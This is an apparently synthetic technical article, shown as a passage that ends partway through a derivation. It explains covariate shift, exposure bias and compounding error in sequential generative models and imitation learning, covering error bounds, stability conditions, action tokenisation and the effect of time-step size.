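# Covariate Shift and Compounding Error in Sequential Generative Models

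## How step-by-step generation leaves the training data

A sequential generative model builds a trajectory, a sequence of states ordered in time. It takes the current state as input, produces the next one, and uses that output as the input for the following step. Weather forecasting, video generation and robot control all use such models. In the weather model of *GenCast* (2023), each state describes the whole atmosphere and each step covers 12 hours, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps. The driving model in *DISK* (2026) produces the next view of the road and the car's own movement at each step.

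The word "generative" refers to sampling. Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, the lecture notes of an MIT course, define generation as drawing a sample from the distribution that the training data came from. For a trajectory, the model needs only a distribution over the next state given the current one, and it can chain the draws:

p(x₁, …, x_N | x₀) = p(x₁ | x₀) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x_N₋₁)

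Levang, Bartolić and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* but call it an approximation, because the newest state may not contain all the relevant information about the past. *GenCast* takes the last two states as input, and many video models take all the earlier frames. Each step covers a physical time Δ, called the time step, so a horizon of length T needs T/Δ steps.

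### A path along a curved lane

For example, a model might draw a path along a lane that is 40 mm wide, printed on a large sheet of paper, and bends gently to the left. The state is the pen's position, and each step moves the pen 10 mm. A careful draughtsman drew the training paths, all within 2 mm of the centre line.

The usual way to train such a model is one-step training. The engineer splits the recorded paths into pairs of consecutive points and adjusts the model until its output for the first point in each pair is close to the second. The input always comes from the record, never from the model. This method is also called teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It is efficient because it turns one long sequence into many small prediction problems that a computer can solve in parallel.

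When the model is used, in a process called a rollout, someone puts the pen at the start of the lane, the model produces a point, and that point becomes the next input. A metre of lane takes 100 steps, and the model receives no recorded points after the start.

If the trained model places each point 1 mm too far to the right, a test on recorded pairs shows a 1 mm error every time, because each pair starts from a real point. In a rollout, the second input is already 1 mm off the centre line, and what follows depends on how the model treats off-centre points. We assume the next offset is *a* times the current offset, plus the new 1 mm error. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is general.

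| How the model treats an off-centre point | Offset in mm after steps 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| It steers halfway back to the centre (a = 0.5) | 1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0 |
| It runs parallel to the lane (a = 1) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| It veers further out (a = 1.5) | 1.0, 2.5, 4.8, 8.1, 13.2, 20.8 |

With a = 1, the offset is the sum of six one-step errors. With a = 1.5, the pen has left the lane by the sixth step, though the one-step error on real data is still 1 mm. Compounding error is this growth of the total beyond the sum of the one-step errors measured on real data, and it happens because each error changes the later inputs. With a = 0.5, the offset never passes 2 mm, because nearby trajectories move closer together and old errors shrink toward zero. Mathematicians call this property contraction.

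Using a single value of a for the whole sheet is a simplification. Within 2 mm of the centre, the recorded paths include the draughtsman's small corrections, so a model that fits them well will probably steer back. At 5 mm there are no recorded pairs, so what the network does there doesn't affect the training error. The network's design may happen to make it steer back, or it may run off the paper.

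The first small error can have many sources. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists a network too small to copy the expert, too few demonstrations, randomness in the environment, noisy sensors, and flaws in the demonstrations themselves. None of these is avoidable in practice. Still, a small error does not always grow into a large one. *GenCast* is trained only on single steps, yet its 30-step forecasts are more accurate than those of ENS, the leading ensemble forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF.

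### A shift that the model causes itself

Covariate shift is a standard notion in statistics. "Covariates" is the statistician's word for inputs, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the shift by two conditions. Write x for the input and y for the correct output:

p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), while p_train(y | x) = p_use(y | x)

The book's example of covariate shift is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pictures change, but what counts as a cat does not. On the lane, x is the current point and y is the next point the draughtsman would choose. The draughtsman's rule stays fixed while the points where the model must apply it move outwards.

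In the cartoon case somebody else swapped the pictures. In a rollout the model does the swapping. Let q_n be the distribution of inputs at step n, and let m(x′ | x) be the model's distribution over next states. Then

q_n₊₁(x′) = ∫ m(x′ | x) q_n(x) dx

The start comes from real data, so there is no shift at n = 0. Every later q comes from m, so a rollout can move away from the training distribution. Video researchers call this drift.

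Two difficulties follow from the formula. First, nobody can collect the shifted inputs in advance, because they depend on the finished model, and retraining changes them again. Second, low error on held-out recordings, the usual evidence of quality in machine learning, describes the model's behaviour at q₀ but gives little information about its behaviour at q₅₀.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this feedback-driven covariate shift and trace the observation to Dean Pomerleau's work in 1989. Their example is a car that learns from recordings of a human driver (behaviour cloning). In the recordings, the driver's last action almost always predicts the current one, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. A network that relies on this regularity scores very well on held-out recordings. On the road, it brakes once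 by mistake, receives "braking" as its previous action, and brakes again.

De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that the network fails because it mistakes the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that in the cases examined the network can observe every relevant variable, so plain behaviour cloning would recover the expert's rule given unlimited data from every state. They attribute the failure to the error that remains when the data or the network is limited, which concentrates on features that the feedback loop then shifts. They grant that a hidden cause would do harm even with infinite data. If they are right about the common case, the remedy is to change the states the model trains on, and searching for the "true causes" of the expert's actions is unnecessary.

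In text and video generation, the same mismatch is called exposure bias. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the term for language models that train on the real preceding words but then have to continue from their own. Words are discrete, so a model can only choose a better or worse one, but a video frame can be wrong by any small amount, like a car's position in its lane. Po, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *BAgger*, describe exposure bias in video, in which colours over-saturate, detail smooths away and movement becomes less varied. They point out that a human expert can show how to steer a straying car back to the centre of its lane, but nobody can feasibly make by hand the frames that would lead a degraded video back to a good one. *Clean Forcing* (2026) describes the problem in models that generate video in chunks of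 several frames, where each imperfect chunk joins the history on which the next one depends.

In concept shift, the opposite case, the same input has a different correct output in use than in training. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for models of scientific data, writes this as P_S(Y | X) ≠ P_T(Y | X), where S is the training domain and T is the domain of use. In the lane example, this would happen if the draughtsman received a new instruction to keep to the left edge. Even with the pen at a familiar point, exactly on the centre line, the model's answer would then be wrong.

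Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined when the inputs in training and in use do not cover the same region. A pen 15 mm off the centre is one such case. No recorded pair starts there, so the data cannot confirm that the correct output "stays the same", and that claim rests on what the draughtsman would do. For weather, the laws of physics determine the correct output. For a video frame with colours that no camera ever recorded, it is not clear that a correct next frame exists.

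### Velocity, noise and two kinds of step

Much of the theory treats a trajectory as continuous, with the model visiting it at intervals of Δ. The simplest description is an ordinary differential equation, dx/dt = u(x), which assigns a velocity u(x) to every state. In the lane example, the velocity points along the lane on the centre line and tilts back towards the centre line elsewhere. A computer can follow these velocities with the Euler method, which takes short straight steps, x_next = x + Δ·u(x). If the sideways part of the velocity is −θ times the offset from the centre line, for some positive number θ, the offset shrinks as exp(−θt) under the differential equation. This is the simplest form of contraction.

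A stochastic differential equation adds randomness to the velocity: dx = u(x) dt + σ dW, where W is a continuous random walk and σ sets the strength of the noise. Many textbooks call u the drift, but "velocity" avoids confusion with drift away from the training data. A computer approximates the equation in steps of x_next = x + Δ·u(x) + √Δ·σ·ε, where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. As Δ shrinks, the noise term shrinks more slowly than the velocity term, so at Δ = 0.01 the velocity contributes 0.01·u and the noise 0.1·σ. If the velocity is a pull toward the centre equal to −θ times the offset, the pull and the noise balance, and the offsets settle into a normal distribution with variance σ²/(2θ). With θ = 0.5 and σ = 1, in millimetres and seconds, the pen stays within 2 mm of the centre about 95 per cent of the time, which is roughly how much the recorded paths wobble.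 Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Neural SDEs as a Unified Approach to Continuous-Domain Sequence Modeling*, build a sequence model directly on this equation, with one network for the velocity and another for the noise strength, both trained on pairs of consecutive states.

Diffusion and flow-matching models, which underlie most image generators, offer another way to draw the next state. Training mixes a real next state z with random noise ε in the proportion s·z + (1 − s)·ε, and the network learns to predict z − ε, the direction from noise to data. The network also receives the current state as input. Sampling starts from pure noise at s = 0 and follows the predicted directions to s = 1. A diffusion model adds some fresh noise on the way, while a flow model does not. Where the lane forks, a network trained to minimise the squared distance to the recorded next point predicts a point between the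 branches, because it learns their average. A sampler can instead return left on one draw and right on the next.

These models therefore use differential equations too, but the variable s is not time. Shen and Cheng call it "pseudo-time". It measures how much noise remains in a single draw, and the steps along it are denoising steps, though the diffusion literature often calls them timesteps. *Learning to Assimilate* (2025) distinguishes the two by writing physical time as a subscript and the denoising step as a superscript. *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture* (2026) predicts how a crack spreads through a material over a rollout of 50 time steps. It makes three predictions per time step, and each prediction takes 1,000 denoising steps, so one trajectory requires 150,000 network evaluations. Only 50 of those evaluations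 are followed by a new state entering the history, which is where the model's own output replaces real data. Doubling the number of denoising steps refines each draw but leaves the rollout at 50 time steps.

### Errors that resemble drift

A rollout can miss its target for reasons unrelated to covariate shift, and the remedies differ.

Discretisation error arises because a computer approximates a curve with short straight lines, so it occurs even if the velocity is exactly right. Suppose the lane bends with a radius of 500 mm. A straight step of 10 mm from the centre line ends 0.1 mm outside it. A 5 mm step ends 0.025 mm outside, so two of them add up to about half the error of one 10 mm step. Shrinking the step size Δ therefore reduces discretisation error towards zero, but it does not necessarily reduce the network's own error. A model that predicts the next recorded point directly, as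 *GenCast* does for the weather 12 hours ahead, has no discretisation error in physical time, because its training target already lies on the curve. It does have discretisation error within each draw, where more denoising steps reduce it.

Chaos is a property of the system. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states grow apart exponentially under the true laws, so a perfect weather model that starts with a slightly wrong temperature will eventually forecast the wrong storm. But the atmosphere could have produced that storm, and the perfect model is as accurate in that state as in any other. In the lane example, the true rule shrinks an offset, so the growth with a = 1.5 comes from the model's error.

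Real weather models have both drift and chaos. Levang and colleagues point out that learned models do not balance the atmosphere's mass, heat and moisture exactly, and that small imbalances can accumulate over a long rollout. This is drift, because it leads to a state that no real atmosphere would reach. *Integrating GNSS-Derived Zenith Wet Delay into a Weather Foundation Model* (2026) rolls out two models that had no multi-step training, in 6-hour steps up to 114 hours, and finds that the errors in rain and wind grow smoothly. This is good evidence against runaway error within 19 steps. It does not show how much of the growth comes from drift, because chaos also increases the distance from the observed weather.

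Sampling noise is often not an error. *GenCast* starts every step from fresh random noise, so repeated runs from one initial state give different forecasts, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the weather is. On the lane, a path that wanders 1 mm to the left is not an error if the draughtsman's paths wander as much. A fair test compares many rollouts with many recorded paths, because a single rollout will differ from any single recording. Suppressing the noise can also do harm. The crack-growth model averages its three predictions and feeds the average back as the next input, and an average varies less than the individual samples. At a fork in the lane, the average of a left turn and a right turn is a point between the branches, where no recorded path has been.

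## Compounding error in imitation learning

Most proven results about compounding error come from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A robot or car carries out the action, and the physical world produces the next state.

In the late 1980s, a small neural network called ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau describes it in *ALVINN*, a paper for a 1988 conference. The network had 1,217 inputs, nearly all from a video camera and a laser range finder, and 45 outputs that represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It was trained on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles, each labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. On new artificial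 pictures, it came within two steering units of the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, on sunny autumn days.

So the network could be far off in one picture out of ten and still stay on the path, probably because its training pictures included views from a van that was already off-centre, paired with the steering that leads back. Pomerleau expected trouble if the network learned from a human driver instead, because it would also have to see how to recover from a mistake. A good driver makes few mistakes, so the network would see few recoveries. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver's reactions in under five minutes, so the shortage of recovery examples became a practical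 problem.

ALVINN also had a feedback loop like the braking car in Spencer and colleagues' example. One of its outputs indicated whether the road was lighter than its surroundings, and this output became an input for the next image. Since this value rarely changes between images, the network could have scored well by copying it. Pomerleau therefore set this input randomly early in training.

### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

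Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a task takes T decisions, with time counted in steps so that Δ = 1, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps of the expert's own trajectories. A test on held-out recordings measures exactly this number. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

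J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost. If each mistake cost 1 and had no effect on later inputs, the extra cost would be only εT.

The proof is short. Write ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T for the error rates at the separate steps, so that they add up to εT.

1. Start the expert and the learner in the same state, and let the same chance events happen to both. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states.
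2. Consider the step t at which their actions first differ. Up to that moment the learner is in a state that the expert also visits, so the probability that the first difference falls at step t is at most ε_t.
3. From step t onwards nothing is known about the learner. In the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step and the expert pays 0, a difference of T − t + 1, which is at most T.
4. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding over all steps gives at most T·(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = εT².

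The last step is exact only if every mistake falls on the first decision. Suppose the lane forks at its start, and the learner takes the wrong branch with probability εT but copies the draughtsman perfectly everywhere else on his paths. Its error rate, averaged over T decisions, is ε. The wrong branch costs 1 at each of T steps, so the expected extra cost is εT · T = εT². With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner that is right in 99.9 per cent of decisions takes the wrong branch in one trajectory out of ten, and its expected extra cost is 10. Ross and colleagues quote the same kind of formula for the 2010 paper's example, (1 − εT)·J(expert) + εT².

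Mistakes spread evenly over the steps do about half as much damage. If the learner leaves the lane with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns, its expected cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the horizon almost quadruples the cost. The draughtsman could return to the lane in a single step, but the learner can't learn this from his recordings because they never show him doing it.

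The same thing happens when a model only continues a sequence and controls nothing. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model has error rate ε when it predicts each output from the previous correct one. When the model runs on its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

Suppose a sequence is built from two symbols, each of which determines the next, and a model makes an error with probability ε at each step. After one error, the model continues the wrong sequence until another error flips it back. With ε = 0.001, it makes 4.7 mistakes on average in 100 steps, compared with the 0.1 expected from one-step testing. For small ε, the expected number of mistakes in T steps grows as εT², and over very long sequences the model is wrong half the time.

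The extra cost can grow quadratically when the error rate is measured on the expert's states. Ross and colleagues also prove that if the learner has error rate ε on the states it reaches itself, and a single wrong action costs at most u once the expert takes over, the extra cost is at most uεT. When the expert recovers quickly, u is a small constant and the growth is linear in T. Their algorithm, DAgger, is designed to achieve linear growth by having the expert label the states the learner reaches.

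### How the horizon penalty can vanish

The εT² theorem takes ε as given. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra asked how large the error is after training on n recorded trajectories, for a learner that minimises the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actual action. Language models train with the same loss. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and its policy is one of a finite set Π. As Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, restate the result, the extra cost is then at most of order

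H · log|Π| / n

Here H is the number of steps, written T above. Since the total cost can be as large as H, the loss as a share of the worst possible loss does not depend on the horizon. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recordings, log|Π|/n is about 0.014, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The argument treats a whole trajectory as one data point. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the world's probabilities for the next states. The world's factors are the same for every policy, so minimising the summed log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions by a constant times log|Π|/n. This distance is ½∫(√p − √q)², where p and q are the two probability densities.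 For a deterministic expert, it also bounds the total variation distance, ½∫|p − q|, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. If a trajectory goes wrong with probability 0.014 and a wrong trajectory has cost at most H, the extra cost is at most 0.014·H.

This does not contradict the εT² theorem. Each recording contains T decisions, so the error rate per decision can fall as 1/(nT), and εT² then comes to T/n. The benefit disappears if the policy must learn a separate rule for each step, because log|Π| then grows with H. Cao and Xie cite a 2020 result by Rajaraman and colleagues that H²/n is the best possible rate for lookup-table policies. When the expert is stochastic, the bound is H·√(log|Π|/n), which shrinks more slowly with n but still has only one factor of H.

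### Why continuous actions break the premise

Both results require the learner to match the expert's action distribution in total variation distance. For a deterministic expert, this distance is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's. That probability is the expected zero-one loss, where the loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. This loss makes sense for chess moves or words, but if the draughtsman turns his pen by 3.27 degrees and the learner turns it by 3.2700001, the loss is still 1.

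Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's worst-case zero-one loss can stay at 1 however much data it sees. The learner sees n exact values of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that never changes faster than its input. The typical distance between its guess and the true value can still shrink as 1/n. For the proof, they build the function as a sum of more cosine waves than there are data points, with random weights. The n values determine only n combinations of the weights. At almost any new input, the true value therefore still has a continuous distribution over a range, and any single guess has probability zero of matching it exactly.

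With ε = 1, the εT² theorem bounds the extra cost by T², which is vacuous because the cost can never exceed T. The log-loss bound fails for the same reason. A learner can still make the distance between its action and the expert's small, so the question becomes how small differences in action affect the system.

### Exponential stability

Control engineers describe this with stability. Write x_next = f(x, u) for the dynamics, the rule by which state x and action u produce the next state. Take two copies of the system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system has exponential incremental stability if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any starting states and any actions,

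‖x_t₊₁ − x′_t₊₁‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ_k Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖

The sum runs over steps k from 1 to t. The effect of any difference in the starting state or the actions shrinks by the factor ρ per step, though it may first grow by a factor of up to C. This is contraction that allows a temporary increase. The lane model that steered halfway back at every step satisfies this condition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

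The property can hold in open loop, when the actions follow a fixed list, or in closed loop, when a policy reacts to the state. Open-loop stability is common in robotics. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot arm that receives target positions. A fast low-level controller pulls the arm to each target, so two arms with the same targets soon move alike, wherever they started.

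If the learner's own closed loop is stable, the extra cost from compounding error stays bounded however long the task is. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error on the expert's states, where L measures how sharply the policy reacts to a change of state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L = 1, the factor is 6. But the learner doesn't have access to the dynamics f, so it can't check whether its own policy is stable, and the stability of the expert's policy doesn't guarantee that it is.

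### The exponential lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues study a setting that looks as easy as possible. The system is exponentially stable, both in open loop and in closed loop with the expert. The expert is deterministic and smooth, and the recordings contain no noise. The learner can be any simply-stochastic policy with a smooth average action. Such a policy chooses its action from the current state alone and may add random noise, as long as the noise has the same distribution in every state. Ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth network fits this description.

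Let ε now stand for the error on the expert's states measured as a distance: the root-mean-square difference between the two actions, summed over the H steps. The authors construct a family of problems in which a learner can bring ε down to any chosen power of the number of recordings, for instance 1/n. For every learner of the permitted kind, the family nevertheless contains a problem in which the extra cost is at least a constant times

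min{ 1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²) }

L limits how fast the policy's average action can change with the state, and M limits its curvature. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. When ε is 1/n, a learner needs about twice as many recordings for every 14 additional steps to keep the bound the same. The cap 1/(ML²) is lower for policies that are allowed more curvature.

The theorem holds for any training method, including behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning (which infers the expert's goals) and offline reinforcement learning (which may know the costs), provided that the learner cannot try anything out in the real system. The large errors also need not be rare. In a companion theorem, the expert's cost is always zero, while the learner's cost reaches the same order with at least a fixed probability.

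### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof rests on two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart. In the core of the construction, the state has a sideways coordinate s, which should stay at zero, and a second coordinate z. With the free parameter of the construction set to 1/4, the two systems are:

| | Next s | Next z |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.25·s + 0.375·z + u_s | −0.375·s + 0.5·z + u_z |
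| System B | −0.94·s + 0.375·z + u_s | 0.5·z + u_z |

Both systems are stable when no action is applied. In system B, a sideways offset s switches sides and shrinks slightly at each step. In system A, s would grow by a quarter per step on its own, but it pushes z in the opposite direction, and z then pulls s back.

Each system has its own expert, who brings s to zero in a single step. When a recording starts with s = 0, both experts apply u_s = −0.375·z to cancel z's effect on s, and they let z halve at every step. The recordings from A and B are therefore identical, with s = 0 throughout.

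A learner that copies the experts also cancels the effect of z on s, which removes the mechanism that kept system A stable. How a sideways offset changes then depends on the learner's own response to it, u_s = r·s, and the recordings contain no information about r. At each step the offset is multiplied by 1.25 + r in system A and by −0.94 + r in system B. These factors play the same role as *a* in the lane example.

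| Learner's response r | Factor in system A | Factor in system B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (the expert for A) | 0 | −2.19 |
| 0.94 (the expert for B) | 2.19 | 0 |
| 0 (no response) | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| −0.16 (best compromise) | 1.09 | −1.09 |

An offset dies out only if the factor multiplying it at each step lies between −1 and 1. This requires r between −2.25 and −0.25 for system A, and between −0.06 and 1.94 for system B. These ranges do not overlap, so offsets grow in at least one of the systems for any smooth response the learner has. Even with the best compromise value of r, an offset grows about 90-fold in 50 steps.

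Linear rules like those above can be copied exactly from a few noise-free recordings, so they don't produce an initial error. The construction therefore includes a second region of the state space, where the expert follows a curved function that no learner can recover exactly from n examples. Half of the trajectories start there. The expert lands exactly on zero and stays there, while the learner lands at a sideways distance equal to its own error, which later steps multiply.

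The learner could avoid compounding error by not acting at all, since both systems are stable when left alone. But it would then fail to imitate the expert in the states that the recordings cover, and the resulting loss is the cap in the theorem. If the learner knew which system it faced, it could choose a safe r, and the lower bound would no longer hold.

The theorem is a worst-case result that guarantees such problems exist but gives no estimate of how many real robots resemble them. Its construction is delicate because the expert cancels exactly the coupling that made one of the systems safe. One part of the construction is ordinary, though. A skilled expert's recordings hardly vary in some directions, so the learner's response in those directions is a matter of chance.

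### Policies that escape, and data that help

The lower bound assumes a policy that is smooth, depends only on the current state and has the same noise in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction fails if any one of these conditions is dropped. They explain this with a one-variable system, x_next = ±ρ·x + u with ρ > 1, in which the learner knows ρ but not the sign. The right action, −ρx for a plus sign and +ρx for a minus sign, brings the state to zero, while the wrong one multiplies its magnitude by 2ρ.

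A policy with a clock can alternate between the two actions, so one of its first two will be correct. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the system's response to its first action and choose correctly from then on.

A non-smooth policy needs neither. It divides the possible distances from zero into bands and alternates between the two actions from one band to the next. If the action is wrong, the state jumps outwards until it reaches a band with the other action. The state reaches zero within a few steps and never grows by more than (2ρ)².

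Randomness that depends on the state also helps, but less. The policy can choose between −ρx and +ρx by a fair coin toss at every step. Each toss has an even chance of setting the state to zero for good, so a nonzero state survives t steps with probability 2^−t, but by then it has grown by a factor of (2ρ)^t. Because the cost per step cannot exceed 1, the rare huge errors add little to the expected cost. With ρ = 2 and a starting error of 0.0001, the expected cost at any step stays below 0.01, though this bound is still a hundred times the starting error. The paper proves that, in its main construction, a broad class of smooth random policies cannot avoid a loss of this kind under a cost measure that gives more weight to rare large errors.

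Better data can prevent compounding error even in plain behaviour cloning. If the expert's states are spread out, with a probability density that changes gradually in every direction, and the expert's closed loop is stable, the extra cost grows only linearly with the horizon H, apart from a small term for the edges of the distribution. This is because a smooth policy that is accurate on average over these states must also be accurate in a small neighbourhood of each one, which is where its own errors take it. A deterministic expert does not create this spread, so the spread has to come from varied starting points or from noise added during the demonstrations.

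If the system is unstable without the expert, even the clever policies above are not enough in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct smooth systems that the expert stabilises but in which every learner, even one with memory and arbitrary randomness, has an error of at least a constant times min{2^H · ε, 1}. At H = 20, 2^H is already about a million. The result requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of H (about 43 variables for 100 steps). In one dimension, tricks like those above still work, because a learner can quickly try both signs of one unknown but not every combination of signs for dozens of unknowns. Zhang and colleagues write that only a change to the demonstrations can help here, not a change to the algorithm.

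### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their hard stable system with four state variables. They trained each policy on 8,192 expert trajectories and tested it from 80 starting points, in rollouts of up to 32 steps. They measured the largest sideways offset during each rollout, which is zero for the expert.

When plain behaviour cloning was used with a network trained on squared error, its errors clearly compounded. During a single training run, its error on held-out expert data fell while its rollout error rose. Diffusion Policy, which samples each action from a diffusion model, did better. Predicting a chunk of 4 or 8 actions and executing it without new observations did better still, and the chunked policies' error did not grow exponentially. Within a chunk, the policy cannot react to its own errors, so the system's open-loop stability has time to damp them.

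Two baselines involved no learning, one feeding the system random actions and the other feeding it none. Both had larger errors than the learned policies at first, but their errors did not accumulate, and over longer rollouts they beat every learned policy. Since the system itself is stable, this confirms that feedback between the policy and the system caused the learned policies' errors to grow. It also shows a weakness of the measure, since a policy can score well by staying near zero even if it does nothing the expert does.

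The experiment supports the theory in a system built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, with small networks and short horizons. It provides little evidence about how much this effect contributes to Diffusion Policy's success on real robots. The usual explanation for that success is that the policy can represent several ways of doing a task, but this cannot explain the gain in the experiment because the expert had only one way.

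### Why discrete tokens suffer less

A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it can match the expert's choice exactly. Its zero-one loss can therefore approach zero, and both the εT² theorem and the log-loss result apply. A correct token adds no error to the next input, unlike a generated video frame, which carries a small error forward.

The blog post *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models* adds two practical reasons. The first is that a language model's next output is always a valid token, however far the model strays. This is the weaker reason, because a valid token can still be the wrong one, as in the two-symbol sequence, where every symbol is valid and half of them are eventually wrong. The second is that the model's training text is so varied that it already includes a great deal of strange and faulty writing. This reason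 fits the theorem on spread-out data.

Many robot models also cut continuous actions into tokens, which introduces a rounding error that more data does not remove. On the lane, for example, the pen's direction could be rounded to the nearest whole degree. The learner could then pick the correct token every time and still be up to half a degree off, which moves the pen about 0.09 mm sideways per 10 mm step. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can compound exponentially like any other.

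Cao and Xie prove that, in behaviour cloning with log loss on tokenised actions, the error caused by rounding grows only polynomially in H if the system is stable around the expert's trajectories and the tokenised policy is probabilistically smooth. A policy is smooth in this sense if it chooses nearly the same actions with nearly the same probabilities in nearby states. They also show that the error can grow exponentially if the policy is smooth only in the ordinary sense that nearby states lead to nearby actions. Making tokens by dividing each action variable into equal bins works fairly well, but a learned set of tokens can violate the probabilistic smoothness condition even when its rounding error on the expert's data is small.

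Tokens therefore make the error rate meaningful again, but they do not remove the need for stability. A text generator does not need stability because its tokens are the states, so nothing is rounded.

### A generator is its own dynamics

When a model generates a trajectory, its "action" u is the next state or the displacement to it. The dynamics are therefore x_next = u or x_next = x + u, and they are known exactly because no robot or outside world comes between one output and the next input.

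This means no hidden system A or B can turn a reasonable response into a bad one. The two-systems proof depends on not knowing which system is present, so the 1.05^H theorem does not apply as it stands. In principle, an engineer could measure whether the trained network moves nearby states apart and reject it if it does, but this is hard in practice because a video model has millions of state variables. Requiring contraction everywhere would also be wrong, since the atmosphere really does drive nearby states apart, and paths that start almost together have to separate where a lane forks.

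But nothing outside the model damps its errors either. A robot arm with a good position controller recovers from small disturbances whatever the policy does, but when a video model produces a frame that is slightly too bright, only the model can correct the brightness. The response r depends only on the network, and if the recorded frames never vary in brightness, one-step training leaves r undetermined. In the two-systems proof, each system has safe values of r, but no value is safe in both, so a learner that cannot tell the systems apart has no safe choice. For a generator, a safe choice may exist, but the training loss does not favour it over an unsafe one.

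The guarantee for stable learners carries over. If the network contracts by a factor ρ per step, the accumulated error stays below the largest one-step error divided by 1 − ρ, which is why the offset on the lane never passed 2 mm. The εT² bound carries over for discrete sequences, as Kääriäinen's example shows. For continuous states, the zero-one loss fails again if the current state fully determines the next. If the recorded process is random and its next state has a smooth probability density, a model can match that density closely, and the log-loss argument for random experts can be used. Real video frames probably fall between these two cases, since they occupy a very small part of the space of possible images.

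In all of these results, H is the number of steps rather than the duration in seconds, so a ten-second trajectory has H = 100 when the time step Δ is 0.1 seconds and H = 1,000 when it is 0.01 seconds.

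## Why a smaller time step can make the total error larger

Cutting Δ tenfold makes a rollout take ten times as many steps, each of which can add error, so the total error falls only if each step becomes more than ten times as accurate. Numerical solvers for differential equations easily meet this condition, which is why engineers tend to expect smaller steps to be safer, but learned models often do not.

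### How one-step errors add up

Write G for the true rule that carries a state forward by Δ, and M for the trained model's version of it. After n steps the true state is x_n, the rollout has reached x̂_n, and the error is e_n = x̂_n − x_n. The next error has two parts:

e_n₊₁ = [M(x_n) − G(x_n)] + [M(x̂_n) − M(x_n)]

The first bracket is ε, the one-step error on a real state, which a test on recorded data measures. The second bracket is the existing error after one more model step. When errors are small, it is about a·e_n, where a is the same factor as in the lane example. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) make this split for models of chaotic physical systems in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*. They point out that one-step training reduces ε but does not limit a.

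If ε and a stay the same from step to step, the errors form a geometric series:

e_n = ε·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1)) = ε·(a^n − 1)/(a − 1)

With ε = 1 mm, a = 1.5 and n = 6, this gives 20.8 mm, which is how far the pen missed the centre of the lane.

To bring in physical time, suppose that nearby states separate at a rate L per second, so that a is about 1 + LΔ. L is positive in a chaotic system and negative under contraction. Over the T/Δ steps of a rollout, the growth (1 + LΔ)^(T/Δ) is close to e^(LT) when Δ is small. The series becomes

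total error ≈ (ε/Δ) · (e^(LT) − 1)/L

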